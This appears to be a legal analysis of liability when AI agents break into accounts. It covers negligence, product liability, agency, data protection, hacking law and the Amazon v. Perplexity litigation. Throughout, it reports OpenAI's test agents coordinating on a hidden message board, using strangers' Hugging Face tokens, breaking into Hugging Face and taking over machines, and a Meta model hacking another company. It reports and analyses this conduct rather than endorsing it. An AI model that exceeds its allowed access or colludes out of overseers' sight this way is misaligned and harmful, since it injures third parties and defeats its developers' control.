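When a group of agents gets into someone's account, the victim will usually have the best chance of compensation from the company that ran the agents, provided she can prove that the company was careless. How much she recovers may depend on whether the other companies involved can pay. These answers come mostly from older law, because courts have decided few cases about harm from AI. Hugging Face could have brought an important case against OpenAI, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue, according to The Indian Express.

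A break-in could also lead to lawsuits from the breached company's employees, customers whose data the agents exposed, and shareholders if the company's value fell. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) distinguishes people who chose to rely on an agent from outsiders. Account holders are mostly outsiders with no contract to sue under, so they need a claim in negligence, product liability or agency law, or under data protection law in Europe. Hacking statutes also allow some civil claims, but the need to show intent is often an obstacle.

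### Was the company careless?

A negligence claim first requires a duty of care. California's broad general rule makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. But courts there seldom award damages for purely financial loss to someone who had no existing relationship with the defendant. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. English courts are similarly reluctant to award such damages.

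This is a serious obstacle for account holders. If agents copy a woman's emails and she spends $300 on credit monitoring, she has lost money, but nobody has injured her or damaged her property. She would need to persuade the court to make an exception.

Next, she must show that the company broke its duty by failing to take reasonable care. An essay in Noema argues that developers are liable only if they skip a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. Few precautions are well established for groups of agents. In *AI liability enters the real world*, which discusses the Hugging Face break-in, Penningtons Manches Cooper expects future disputes to examine whether companies imposed adequate controls and monitored their systems properly.

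On that approach, the evidence against OpenAI is fairly strong. Its staff learned of the agents' message board on 27 June but did not take the obvious precaution of stopping the run. OpenAI could answer that it needed to test dangerous abilities before release and that it fixed the store's vulnerability when it understood the problem. A court should be wary of hindsight, since the alert looks more alarming now than it may have looked to the staff on call.

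Causation is a separate question. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. If OpenAI had stopped only the June run, the break-in might still have happened, because agents started a new message board within about a day of the tests resuming on 7 July. If it had kept all the tests off until it understood how agents were communicating, the break-in would probably not have happened. A claimant would therefore want to argue that a careful company would have kept all the tests off until then.

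The harm must also have been foreseeable. In early 2026, a developer could have argued that nobody expected its agents to break into another company. That argument is much weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed their incidents. Meta has also disclosed that one of its models hacked another company during security testing, The Indian Express reports. More incidents would weaken the argument further. OpenAI had a warning before the public did, because its agents had used other people's Hugging Face tokens in May.

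### Autonomous agents and misuse in English law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a statement on liability for AI harm on 7 July 2026, four days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It distinguishes harm that an AI system causes autonomously from harm that a criminal causes by misusing the system. The taskforce's lawyers consider it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for autonomous harm unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. The statement does not bind courts, but judges will probably take it seriously.

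This helps victims in case 3, where one company's agents cause harm that nobody asked for. The company could not avoid liability just because its agents made their own choices, but the victim would still have to prove negligence. How much the company supervised the agents, or should have, would matter a great deal.

Victims in case 1 have a weaker claim against the developer. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the Taskforce's analogy with a knife manufacturer, which knows that someone may misuse a knife but is generally not liable when a criminal stabs someone. The criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. A developer is similarly unlikely to be liable for a fraudster's use of its model, unless the model was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. This exception is harder to satisfy for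 more general-purpose models.

The exception may be more useful in case 2, where someone hijacks other people's agents or robots. A robot manufacturer that learns of a security flaw and leaves it open for a year has had the power and a reason to prevent misuse. The same argument could apply to Meta's support assistant, which had a narrow purpose and powers that Meta had chosen.

In case 4, where agents of different companies interact, each company may have made only a small mistake. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the Taskforce's final statement added material contribution as a possible answer. When several companies each break a duty of care and together cause one harm, a claimant may be able to succeed by showing that each company materially contributed to it, even if no single company's mistake was enough or necessary to cause it. English courts already use this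 approach for some industrial diseases, and the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why they could not use it for AI.

The doctrine of material contribution would help the shopper whose details three companies' agents combined, but she would still have to show that each company she sued was careless. If all three had taken reasonable precautions, she could not recover damages in negligence.

### Can a company blame the AI?

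Since 1 January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46 (originally bill AB 316) has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm.

Lawmakers acted even though the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant using the argument successfully. Air Canada had tried a similar argument after its website's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

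The rule is much narrower than strict liability, since the claimant must still prove every part of her case. Defendants may use other defences, offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, worried that an earlier version would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Lawmakers amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

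If California law applied to the July break-in, OpenAI could not use the agents' choice of Hugging Face as a defense. But it could argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen that choice. Both arguments rely on the agents' autonomy, so a judge would have to make sure the second wasn't just the first in different words.

Srinivasan criticises the rule for not specifying which company loses the defence when three companies' agents interact. On a plain reading, all three lose it if each developed or used AI that allegedly caused the harm. However, the rule does not determine their shares of the fault, and each can still blame the other two. It probably stops them from assigning a share to the agents themselves, because it allows evidence about the fault of another "person or entity", and an agent is legally neither.

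### Is an agent a defective product?

Product liability can spare a victim from proving carelessness. In the United States, commercial sellers are strictly liable for injuries from the foreseeable use of products with defective designs, manufacturing or accompanying information, according to *Insuring emerging risks* (2025). A victim would usually claim that the agent's design was defective. For example, if a company sold an office agent that tries any password it finds, a victim could argue that a safer design was available, in which the agent used only credentials that its operator had given it.

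She would first have to show that the agent was a product, and US courts have traditionally applied these rules to physical goods. In October 2026, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product when it asked a federal court to dismiss three private suits over a shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In November, it asked the court to dismiss amended suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). An agent that can act for itself may look more like a product than a chatbot that only supplies text does, but if a court accepted OpenAI's argument, any claim about defective software would be harder to make.

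Product liability is also a poor fit for the July break-in because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that most of the agents used. It is hard to call something a defective product if nobody has sold or supplied it to customers.

In England, a physical robot is clearly a product, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 only compensates people for death, personal injury and damage to private property. If someone hijacked a cleaning robot and secretly recorded its owner through the camera, the Act would not cover the recordings. The owner would have a much better claim if the hijacker drove the robot into a lit candle and burned down the house. Where strict liability does not apply and nobody was at fault, the Taskforce accepts that the victim bears the loss.

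The hardest product claims would come from case 4. A company that makes a safe component is generally not liable for a dangerous finished product unless it took a substantial part in integrating the component. For example, if a firm builds a dangerous heater with another company's ordinary switch, the switch's manufacturer would not normally have to pay, because the heater's maker chose the switch and could test the combination before selling it.

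Agents can choose one another while working. Srinivasan points out that a court would have to decide whether the coordinating agent's developer had "assembled" a product from parts the developer never selected. For example, a shopping assistant might find a delivery agent online and exchange a customer's details with it, although nobody has tested the two together. The assistant's developer can say that the delivery agent was outside its control, and the delivery agent's developer can say that its product worked as designed.

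A court could reasonably respond that the assistant's developer chose to let it work with unfamiliar agents. The design defect would be the lack of limits on what the assistant could share, not a flaw in any particular agent it worked with. This theory avoids the problem of identifying a finished product, but it requires evidence that a practical limit would have protected the customer.

### Is an agent like an employee?

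The law generally treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, takes that approach even when a program malfunctions in a way the user did not expect. In case 1, the law therefore treats the agents' break-ins as the fraudster's own acts.

This rule is less useful in case 3. It connects the agents' acts to the company that used them, but someone still has to prove that the company did something wrong. Similarly, a driver is not automatically liable when her brakes fail, even though the car is her instrument.

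Vicarious liability (respondeat superior in US law) would be more useful to victims because it applies however carefully an employer supervised its employees. *Insuring emerging risks* suggests that courts could plausibly extend it to agents acting for their designers or users. A victim would then not need to identify the safeguard the company missed.

She would still have to show that the agents had acted within the scope of their work. Employers often have to pay even for conduct they prohibited if the employee was trying to do the job. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test, so their attack on Hugging Face was arguably within that scope. OpenAI could reply that breaking into an unrelated company was too far from the task it had assigned. It is also unclear what counts as a wrong by a machine, since courts judge ordinary negligence by comparing a person's conduct with what a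 reasonable person would have done in the same position.

The Taskforce's lawyers rule out this extension in English law, but they take a different view of duties that a company cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. If an agent harmed a patient, the hospital would probably have to pay even if it had used the agent carefully. A stranger whose mailbox the agent entered would usually have no such relationship with the hospital.

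The comparison with employees is even weaker when agents from different companies work in a chain. Srinivasan notes that respondeat superior depends on someone having authorised the agent to act. If company X's agent recruits company Y's agent without asking anyone, company X can say it never authorised Y's agent. Y's agent may also resemble an outside contractor, and businesses are generally not liable for their contractors' wrongs.

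### How is the loss divided?

Suppose agents from three companies enter a patient's pharmacy account and change an order. She takes the wrong medicine and becomes seriously ill. Her $1,000,000 loss consists of $800,000 in economic loss, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and $200,000 for pain and distress. A jury assigns 60% of the fault to company A, 30% to B and 10% to C, but A is insolvent and pays nothing.

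| Rule | Patient recovers | Most that C could have to pay her |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Purely several liability | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| California's mixed rule for negligence | $880,000 | $820,000 |

Under full joint and several liability, the patient can collect all her damages from B, C or both. Under purely several liability, B owes $300,000 and C owes $100,000 for the same conduct, and the patient bears A's $600,000 share.

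California uses both rules. *Civil Code section 1431.2* limits each defendant's liability for non-economic loss to its own share of the fault, but keeps joint and several liability for economic loss. The patient can therefore collect the whole $800,000 in economic loss from B and C. Of the $200,000 for her pain and distress, she also gets $60,000 from B (30%) and $20,000 from C (10%). She is left short by the $120,000 that A owed.

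If the patient collects all $800,000 of her economic loss from C, C can ask B to contribute. If they divide that amount in proportion to their fault, B bears $600,000 and C bears $200,000. With its share of the non-economic loss, C pays $220,000 in total, more than twice its 10% share of the original loss.

The California Supreme Court has explained that, before 1986, any defendant at fault in California could have to pay for all of both types of loss. Voters changed the rule because they thought it encouraged claimants to target organisations with money even when there was little basis for finding them at fault. California's *Civil Code section 1431.1* records that reasoning and calls the old approach "the deep pocket rule". The objection is understandable from C's point of view. The counterargument is that someone must bear A's share, and only the patient did nothing wrong.

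The mixed rule has exceptions. In 2020 the California Supreme Court held that someone who commits an intentional wrong cannot use the rule to reduce his liability for non-economic loss. A fraudster who directed the agents would therefore owe the patient all her damages, but she could collect only if she found him and he had money. California appeal courts have also kept joint and several liability for companies in the chain that supplied a single defective product, but the companies in case 4 would rarely belong to such a chain.

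The rule also applies only to claims for personal injury, property damage or wrongful death. If agents copied the patient's records without injuring her, her claim might fall outside the rule, and full joint and several liability could apply. But she would first have to overcome the courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss.

England also allows a victim to recover the whole loss from any company liable for the same damage. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the others under a 1978 law, and the court decides how much each should fairly contribute. The court needs some evidence of what each agent did to set these shares, which is one reason missing logs are a problem.

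### New product liability rules in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes product liability much more useful against software companies, though mostly not for claims over leaked data. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Covered software includes AI systems and software provided as a service, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024). Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

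Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it to recover its own losses. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If an agent deleted a father's family photographs, he could recover the cost of restoring them. He could not claim if the agent only copied them, because the directive's recitals exclude claims based on a privacy infringement alone.

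The directive gives claimants more help with proof. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make a company disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that include the protection of trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that its product was defective. Where technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume either or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

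Disclosure could matter a great deal after an incident involving hundreds of agents, because an account holder rarely has access to a developer's records of what its agents did, or the money to analyse them. The presumptions reduce that disadvantage without making the company automatically liable.

When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. A company also owes the victim the full amount when an outsider's act contributed to the damage. In case 2, if a hijacker used a security defect to drive a robot into someone, the manufacturer could not deduct the hijacker's share.

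Case 4 remains difficult. Courts must consider how a product can be expected to interact with other products, which helps a victim who argues that a shopping assistant was unsafe when dealing with unfamiliar agents. But a manufacturer is responsible for another company's defective component only if the component was within the manufacturer's control, which includes connections the manufacturer authorised or consented to. According to the recitals, making a connection technically possible does not by itself count as consent. The assistant's developer may therefore escape liability for a defect in an agent that the assistant found online.

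### Can victims claim for copied data?

European victims whose messages were copied have a better claim under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which provides compensation for financial and non-financial damage from an infringement. A victim can claim against a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or sometimes against a processor, which handles data for a controller. She must prove that there was an infringement and that it caused her damage. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that an infringement alone is not enough, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness.

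If several controllers or processors are involved in the same processing and responsible for the damage, each is liable for the entire damage. A company avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Companies that pay more than their share can recover the excess from the others.

The fraudster in case 1 is clearly a controller, since he decides what data to take and why. In case 3, a company could argue that it never decided to collect a stranger's data because its agents did so on their own. It would be surprising if this argument succeeded, particularly if the company had told the agents to collect phone numbers. The argument is more plausible if the agents' task didn't involve personal data, and it is uncertain how courts would rule.

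The companies in case 4 will probably dispute whether they were involved in the same processing. The shopping assistant, the retailer's agent and the delivery agent each handled different details for different purposes. The shopper might have to prove what each company did if a court looked at each transfer separately, but she could recover full compensation from one of them if it treated the creation of her profile as one operation.

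### Contracts that pass the risk to customers

A developer can use contracts to move much of the cost to the businesses that deploy its agents. The Taskforce expects companies in an AI supply chain to divide liability among themselves mainly by contract, and Burges Salmon notes that they are free to set performance standards and limit what they owe.

For example, a small retailer might pay $2,400 a year for an agent. The contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees and requires the retailer to reimburse the developer if an outsider sues. The agent then enters a stranger's account and causes a $50,000 loss. The stranger never agreed to these terms, so she can still sue either company if it was at fault. But if the developer pays her, it can demand reimbursement from the retailer, which may be much less able to prevent the next incident.

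Such a contract gives the developer less reason to make its agents safe, and the retailer may be unable to inspect or change the model. The developer can reasonably argue that it cannot watch what every customer does and that the retailer chose which accounts to connect. A fairer contract would make each company pay for harm caused by the decisions it controlled, but small customers seldom have the bargaining power to insist on one.

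An account holder who uses an agent herself may have accepted similar terms. Consumer law can prevent a company from relying on unfair terms, and the EU directive bars contracts from excluding or limiting its protection for injured people.

Contracts between developers and the firms that test their models also matter. Meta blamed its incident on Irregular, an outside evaluation company that it said had accidentally given a model internet access. The contract between Meta and Irregular might determine who ultimately pays, but it would not bind the company that the model hacked.

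### What if the breached company was careless too?

A company that is breached can still owe money to the people whose data it held. The Indian Express reports that plaintiffs may be able to sue the breached company as well as the companies that created or deployed the agent. Each defendant could then claim against the others, and the dispute over how much security was sufficient could be long.

The breached company may also recover less if it was partly at fault. If it sued for £1 million in England and the court held it responsible for a quarter of the loss, it would recover £750,000. According to the Taskforce, contributory negligence can reduce a claim but never defeats it completely. A user who left an access token in a public dataset could also have their claim reduced, although exposing the token doesn't give anyone permission to use the account.

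A customer who did nothing wrong should not receive less because the company that held her data was careless. If that company and the one that ran the agents are both liable, she can claim against both. The company that held her data may be easier to sue, since she knows its name and often has a contract with it.

The GDPR makes such claims easier by requiring the company that held the data to prove that its security was appropriate. The Court of Justice confirmed this in a 2023 case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax authority. It also held that a break-in does not by itself prove poor security, and that a person's fear of future misuse can count as damage.

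If a business covered by California's consumer privacy law fails to keep reasonable security and a thief takes certain unencrypted data, each affected consumer can claim roughly $100 to $800 per incident without proving a financial loss. A breach affecting 10,000 customers could therefore cost the business about $1 million to $8 million, which gives it a good reason to protect their data even if the agents that steal it belong to someone else.

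### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, is the most prominent state case that refers to the July break-in, though it is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on users. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed it on 1 June 2026, before the break-in. The claims include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and violations of the state's law against deceptive business practices, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported in September that a federal judge had returned the case to state court.

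On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of OpenAI's agents going rogue. The motion also seeks limits on children's use of ChatGPT and on how the company describes its safety. OpenAI said it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

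The break-in supports Florida's argument that OpenAI cannot reliably control its systems. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT harmed people in Florida, because the agents were running in an internal test and the main known victims were elsewhere. A strict liability ruling could still affect account holders if it settled whether this kind of software is a product under Florida law. An injunction might prevent future break-ins but would not compensate the people whose tokens the agents used.

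The judge had not ruled on the injunction request when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the request but mentioned no ruling.

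## Do hacking laws apply when no person meant the break-in?

US hacking law applies to a person who sends agents to break into accounts, but probably not to a company whose agents broke in if no one there intended or knew about it. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes intentional access, so proof that a company was careless is not enough.

Account holders have a reason to want the CFAA to apply, because it lets some victims sue without proving a duty of care. Negligence claims for purely financial loss often fail because the victim can't prove that duty.

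### What the CFAA requires

The offence closest to account takeover is in section 1030(a)(2) of the federal criminal code. A person commits it if they intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or go beyond the access they have, and obtain information as a result. The computer can be almost any internet-connected device, including a cleaning robot.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court took "access" to mean entering a computer system or a particular part of one, as National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains. The defendant, a police sergeant, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had broken his department's rules but not the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database.

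Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* describes the Supreme Court's test for authorisation as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either may enter or may not. Someone with a stolen password may not enter, even though the password works.

State of mind is the hardest element to apply to agents. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's rule on unauthorized access, because it did not want to criminalize people who entered someone else's files by mistake or through carelessness. Some of the Act's other offences cover reckless damage, but only if the person entered the computer intentionally.

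A private claimant must prove the same violation and usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The loss can include the reasonable cost of investigating a break-in and restoring data. Hugging Face would almost certainly meet that threshold after the July break-in, but a user who spent $300 on credit monitoring would not meet it alone. The Act also bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, so a victim cannot avoid the intent requirement by arguing that the developer built its agents carelessly.

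### Which of the four cases are hacking?

Hacking laws clearly apply in Case 1, because the fraudster intends to enter the bank accounts and knows that he has no permission. He is guilty even though he never learns which accounts the agents opened, just as a burglar who tries every door in a street is guilty whichever one opens.

The hijacker in case 2 breaks hacking laws when he takes control of the cleaning robots, because each robot is a computer that he has no right to enter. The robots' owners and manufacturer did not intend any of it, so they did not break those laws, though they may owe compensation for poor security under other laws.

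Case 4 may not involve hacking. The agents shared and merged a customer's details, but nobody entered a computer without permission, so her complaint belongs under privacy, contract or negligence law.

Case 3 is the hard one because the agents clearly had no permission to access the other company's records, from which they copied thousands of entries, but the firm only wanted missing phone numbers. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at the firm intended the access. In the United States, a company can be guilty through a single employee who commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

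No such employee is known in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert in June, but the company says it discovered the link to Hugging Face only after the attack had ended. Letting the test continue is good evidence of carelessness, but weak evidence that anyone intended the agents to enter any outsider's servers.

Prosecutors could try to combine what different employees knew. In a 1987 case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court held that a bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. Under that approach, if one engineer knows that a firm's agents can reach the internet and another knows that the agents have collected strangers' passwords, the firm would be treated as knowing both facts. But other courts have been reluctant to combine knowledge this way, and a firm could know both facts without intending the break-in.

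A second incident would create more legal risk for a developer than the first. A company that discovers its agents inside a stranger's account and lets them continue can no longer say it did not know. The same could be true of a company that reruns a test when it is practically certain that agents will break out, since courts often treat that degree of certainty as intent.

### Would English law reach further?

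The result in case 3 is probably the same under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. A developer that did not know what its agents were doing lacks both the intent and the knowledge.

Section 3 covers recklessness about whether an act will impair a computer, for example by making a website unavailable. Even then the defendant must have known that the act itself was unauthorised.

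The English offence is wider than the American one in that it covers causing a computer to perform a function in order to gain access, so a fraudster can be guilty even if none of his agents gets in. But it is harder to use against a large company, because English courts have traditionally looked for the guilty mind among a company's most senior people. An engineer who knew what the agents were doing might not be senior enough. The Act also gives victims no right to sue.

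### Why two programs cannot conspire

Criminal conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime. A company can be a party because the law treats it as a person, but a program can't. OpenAI's agents colluded in the wider sense that Hammond and colleagues use, but they made no agreement that the law would recognize.

A lone fraudster with 500 agents is therefore not a conspirator either. US courts have reached a similar result when a defendant's only partner was a government informant, because the informant never really agreed to commit the crime. The fraudster is still guilty of the break-ins, so this matters little in practice once the agents have entered an account.

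If two people agree to use agents to empty other people's bank accounts, and one of them rents the servers, prosecutors can charge both with conspiracy before any money is taken. Under a rule from *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), each can also be guilty of crimes the other commits to further the plan, if those crimes were reasonably foreseeable. The person who rented the servers could therefore be guilty of breaking into accounts that the other chose.

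The law is less clear when an agent recruits the second person. If a fraudster tells his agent to hire a helper and the helper knows what the job is for, the agent is arguably just a means of communication, like a telephone. But if the agent decides to hire someone without telling the fraudster, it is hard to find any agreement between the two people.

### Is an agent an innocent accomplice?

Someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime is guilty of it. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine for the baby. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son later gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, even though she had planned for the nurse, not the boy, to give the baby the poison.

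The rule fits a fraudster's agents well because, like the child with the bottle, they have no guilty mind in law. The fraudster can't avoid liability just because an agent chose a different account from the one he had in mind, if entering it was the kind of crime he intended.

The rule's wording may cause difficulty in some places. The Model Penal Code, on which many US states based their criminal laws, refers to an "innocent or irresponsible person", and an AI agent is not a person. The federal rule is easier to apply because it covers anyone who wilfully "causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they did it themselves. A court could also skip the rule and treat the AI agent as the fraudster's tool, like a crowbar.

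None of these routes helps in case 3, because they all require a person who intends the crime. Under the innocent agent doctrine, a court can hold a guilty person responsible for an act that someone else performed. There was apparently no such guilty person when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The AI criminal mastermind

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an agent that plans a crime and hires people, whom he calls taskers, to help. A tasker may not know that the job is part of a crime, and the agent can't have criminal intent, so Krook argues that it is unclear who, if anyone, is responsible.

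He develops three scenarios. In the first, a user sets a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it. In the second, the user is anonymous and their intent is unknown. In the third, a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire taskers to carry out parts of it.

Krook's evidence that this could happen is RentAHuman, a website where agents offer people money for small jobs. One job was to bring an agent's user a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona. Krook treats the site as a prototype and acknowledges that some users have called it a scam. It shows that agents can hire people, but it isn't evidence that criminals have used agents to do so.

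Existing law already covers a user who intends the break-in. Suppose a man tells four agents to get into a pensioner's bank account, and one of them pays a courier $40 to collect an envelope containing the pensioner's new bank card. If the courier knows nothing about the plan, she is an innocent agent too, and the man is guilty. If she realises what the envelope contains and delivers it anyway, she may be guilty as well. Investigators may still struggle to find the man, especially if several agents stand between him and the courier.

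The anonymous user is also mainly a problem of proof, since better records might reveal who he was and what he asked for. Krook's argument is strongest when the user has a lawful goal, a situation close to case 3. Complete records could then show that no person wanted the crime.

Krook explains the gap partly by arguing that developers cannot be responsible because they cannot predict what an agent will do. This argument is too broad, because a developer may have good reason to expect that its agents will break into some company's systems without being able to predict which company's. That expectation may not establish the intent that the CFAA requires, but it could support a negligence claim, so a victim could still be compensated despite a gap in criminal law.

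Krook proposes new offences to close the gap. Users and taskers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards would be a crime. Developers would be responsible for public harm and systemic risks under corporate governance rules and strict liability offences. He also considers punishing the agents themselves but finds the idea unsatisfying in practice.

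Strict criminal liability for users seems too harsh. If it is common knowledge that agents behave unexpectedly, a woman who asks an assistant to find a plumber's phone number could become a criminal because the assistant broke into his email. She can't inspect the model or change its training, but the developer can, so Krook's case for strict liability is much better when he applies it to developers.

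### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The most important ruling on agents and hacking law comes from a lawsuit Amazon filed against Perplexity, an AI company, in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet web browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon sued under the CFAA and California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

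Amazon alleged that Perplexity ignored several demands to stop, sent private account information to its own servers, and made the Assistant look like a human visitor. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform*.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* explains that she sided with Amazon on the main question, which was whether the customer's permission or Amazon's counted. Perplexity had to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems and delete the customer data they had collected there.

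She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures had entered Facebook accounts with their owners' consent and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that the continued access was unauthorised, because Facebook could withdraw permission to use its computers even if its users had consented.

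Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction before it took effect. On 4 August, the court set the injunction aside. It based its decision on who had accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not have to decide whose permission mattered.

The answer depended on how Comet works. A customer tells the Assistant to find a product, and the browser on her own computer connects to Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

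Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible because its servers directed the Assistant. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address. The judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on the question and decided that, on the evidence before them, the customer was the one who accessed Amazon. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) quotes their description of the agent as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes".

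The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. A wider reading could have made ordinary customers criminals, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*. If a customer counts as the person entering Amazon, and Amazon's ban makes the entry unauthorised, she might be breaking the CFAA when she sends an agent to buy toothpaste. They reached the same conclusion under California's law.

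They also thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). That concern is reasonable for shopping agents, but it would be a poor defense of an agent that entered accounts without their owners' knowledge.

### What happened after the appeal

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

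Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the lower court. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it could matter a great deal, because the judges had limited their ruling to the evidence they had seen.

At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that Amazon might have a viable claim over what Perplexity's own employees had done (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim avoids the dispute over the agent, since an employee who enters a computer is plainly a person. By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity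 Clear Dismissal Bid*). The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on which machine connected to Amazon, so the answer may differ for a version of the assistant that connects differently.

Amazon has also turned to contract law and technical blocks. In September it began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta, and told Muse's users that unauthorised agents violated conditions the users had accepted. Amazon also complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use stored details without seeing the passwords.

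### The owner's agent and the stranger's password

The Perplexity ruling does not protect an agent that uses a stranger's credential. Comet's customer has her own Amazon account, is allowed to use it, and asked the agent to go there. The dispute is over whether Amazon can stop her from using an agent. When agents enter an account with a stolen password, neither the owner nor the service has agreed to the access.

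The ruling could even make it easier to blame a company for its own agents. If an agent is a tool, whoever uses it is the person accessing the computer. Comet's users were Amazon's customers, but nobody outside OpenAI had instructed the agents in OpenAI's July test. Those agents ran on machines OpenAI controlled, and later also on machines they had taken over. OpenAI would find it hard to name anyone else as the user.

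OpenAI would still have a good defence on intent. A court could decide that the access was OpenAI's and still find that it was not intentional, just as a man whose dog runs into a neighbour's kitchen has not decided to enter it himself. The Ninth Circuit did not need to address this problem, because Amazon's customers knew exactly where they were sending the Assistant.

### Can a group that was not hacked sue OpenAI?

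On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit in New York, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. The suit appears to be the first against OpenAI over the break-in, according to California Political Review. LASST says that, as far as it knows, no autonomous agent has hacked it. After Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue, LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that somebody had to.

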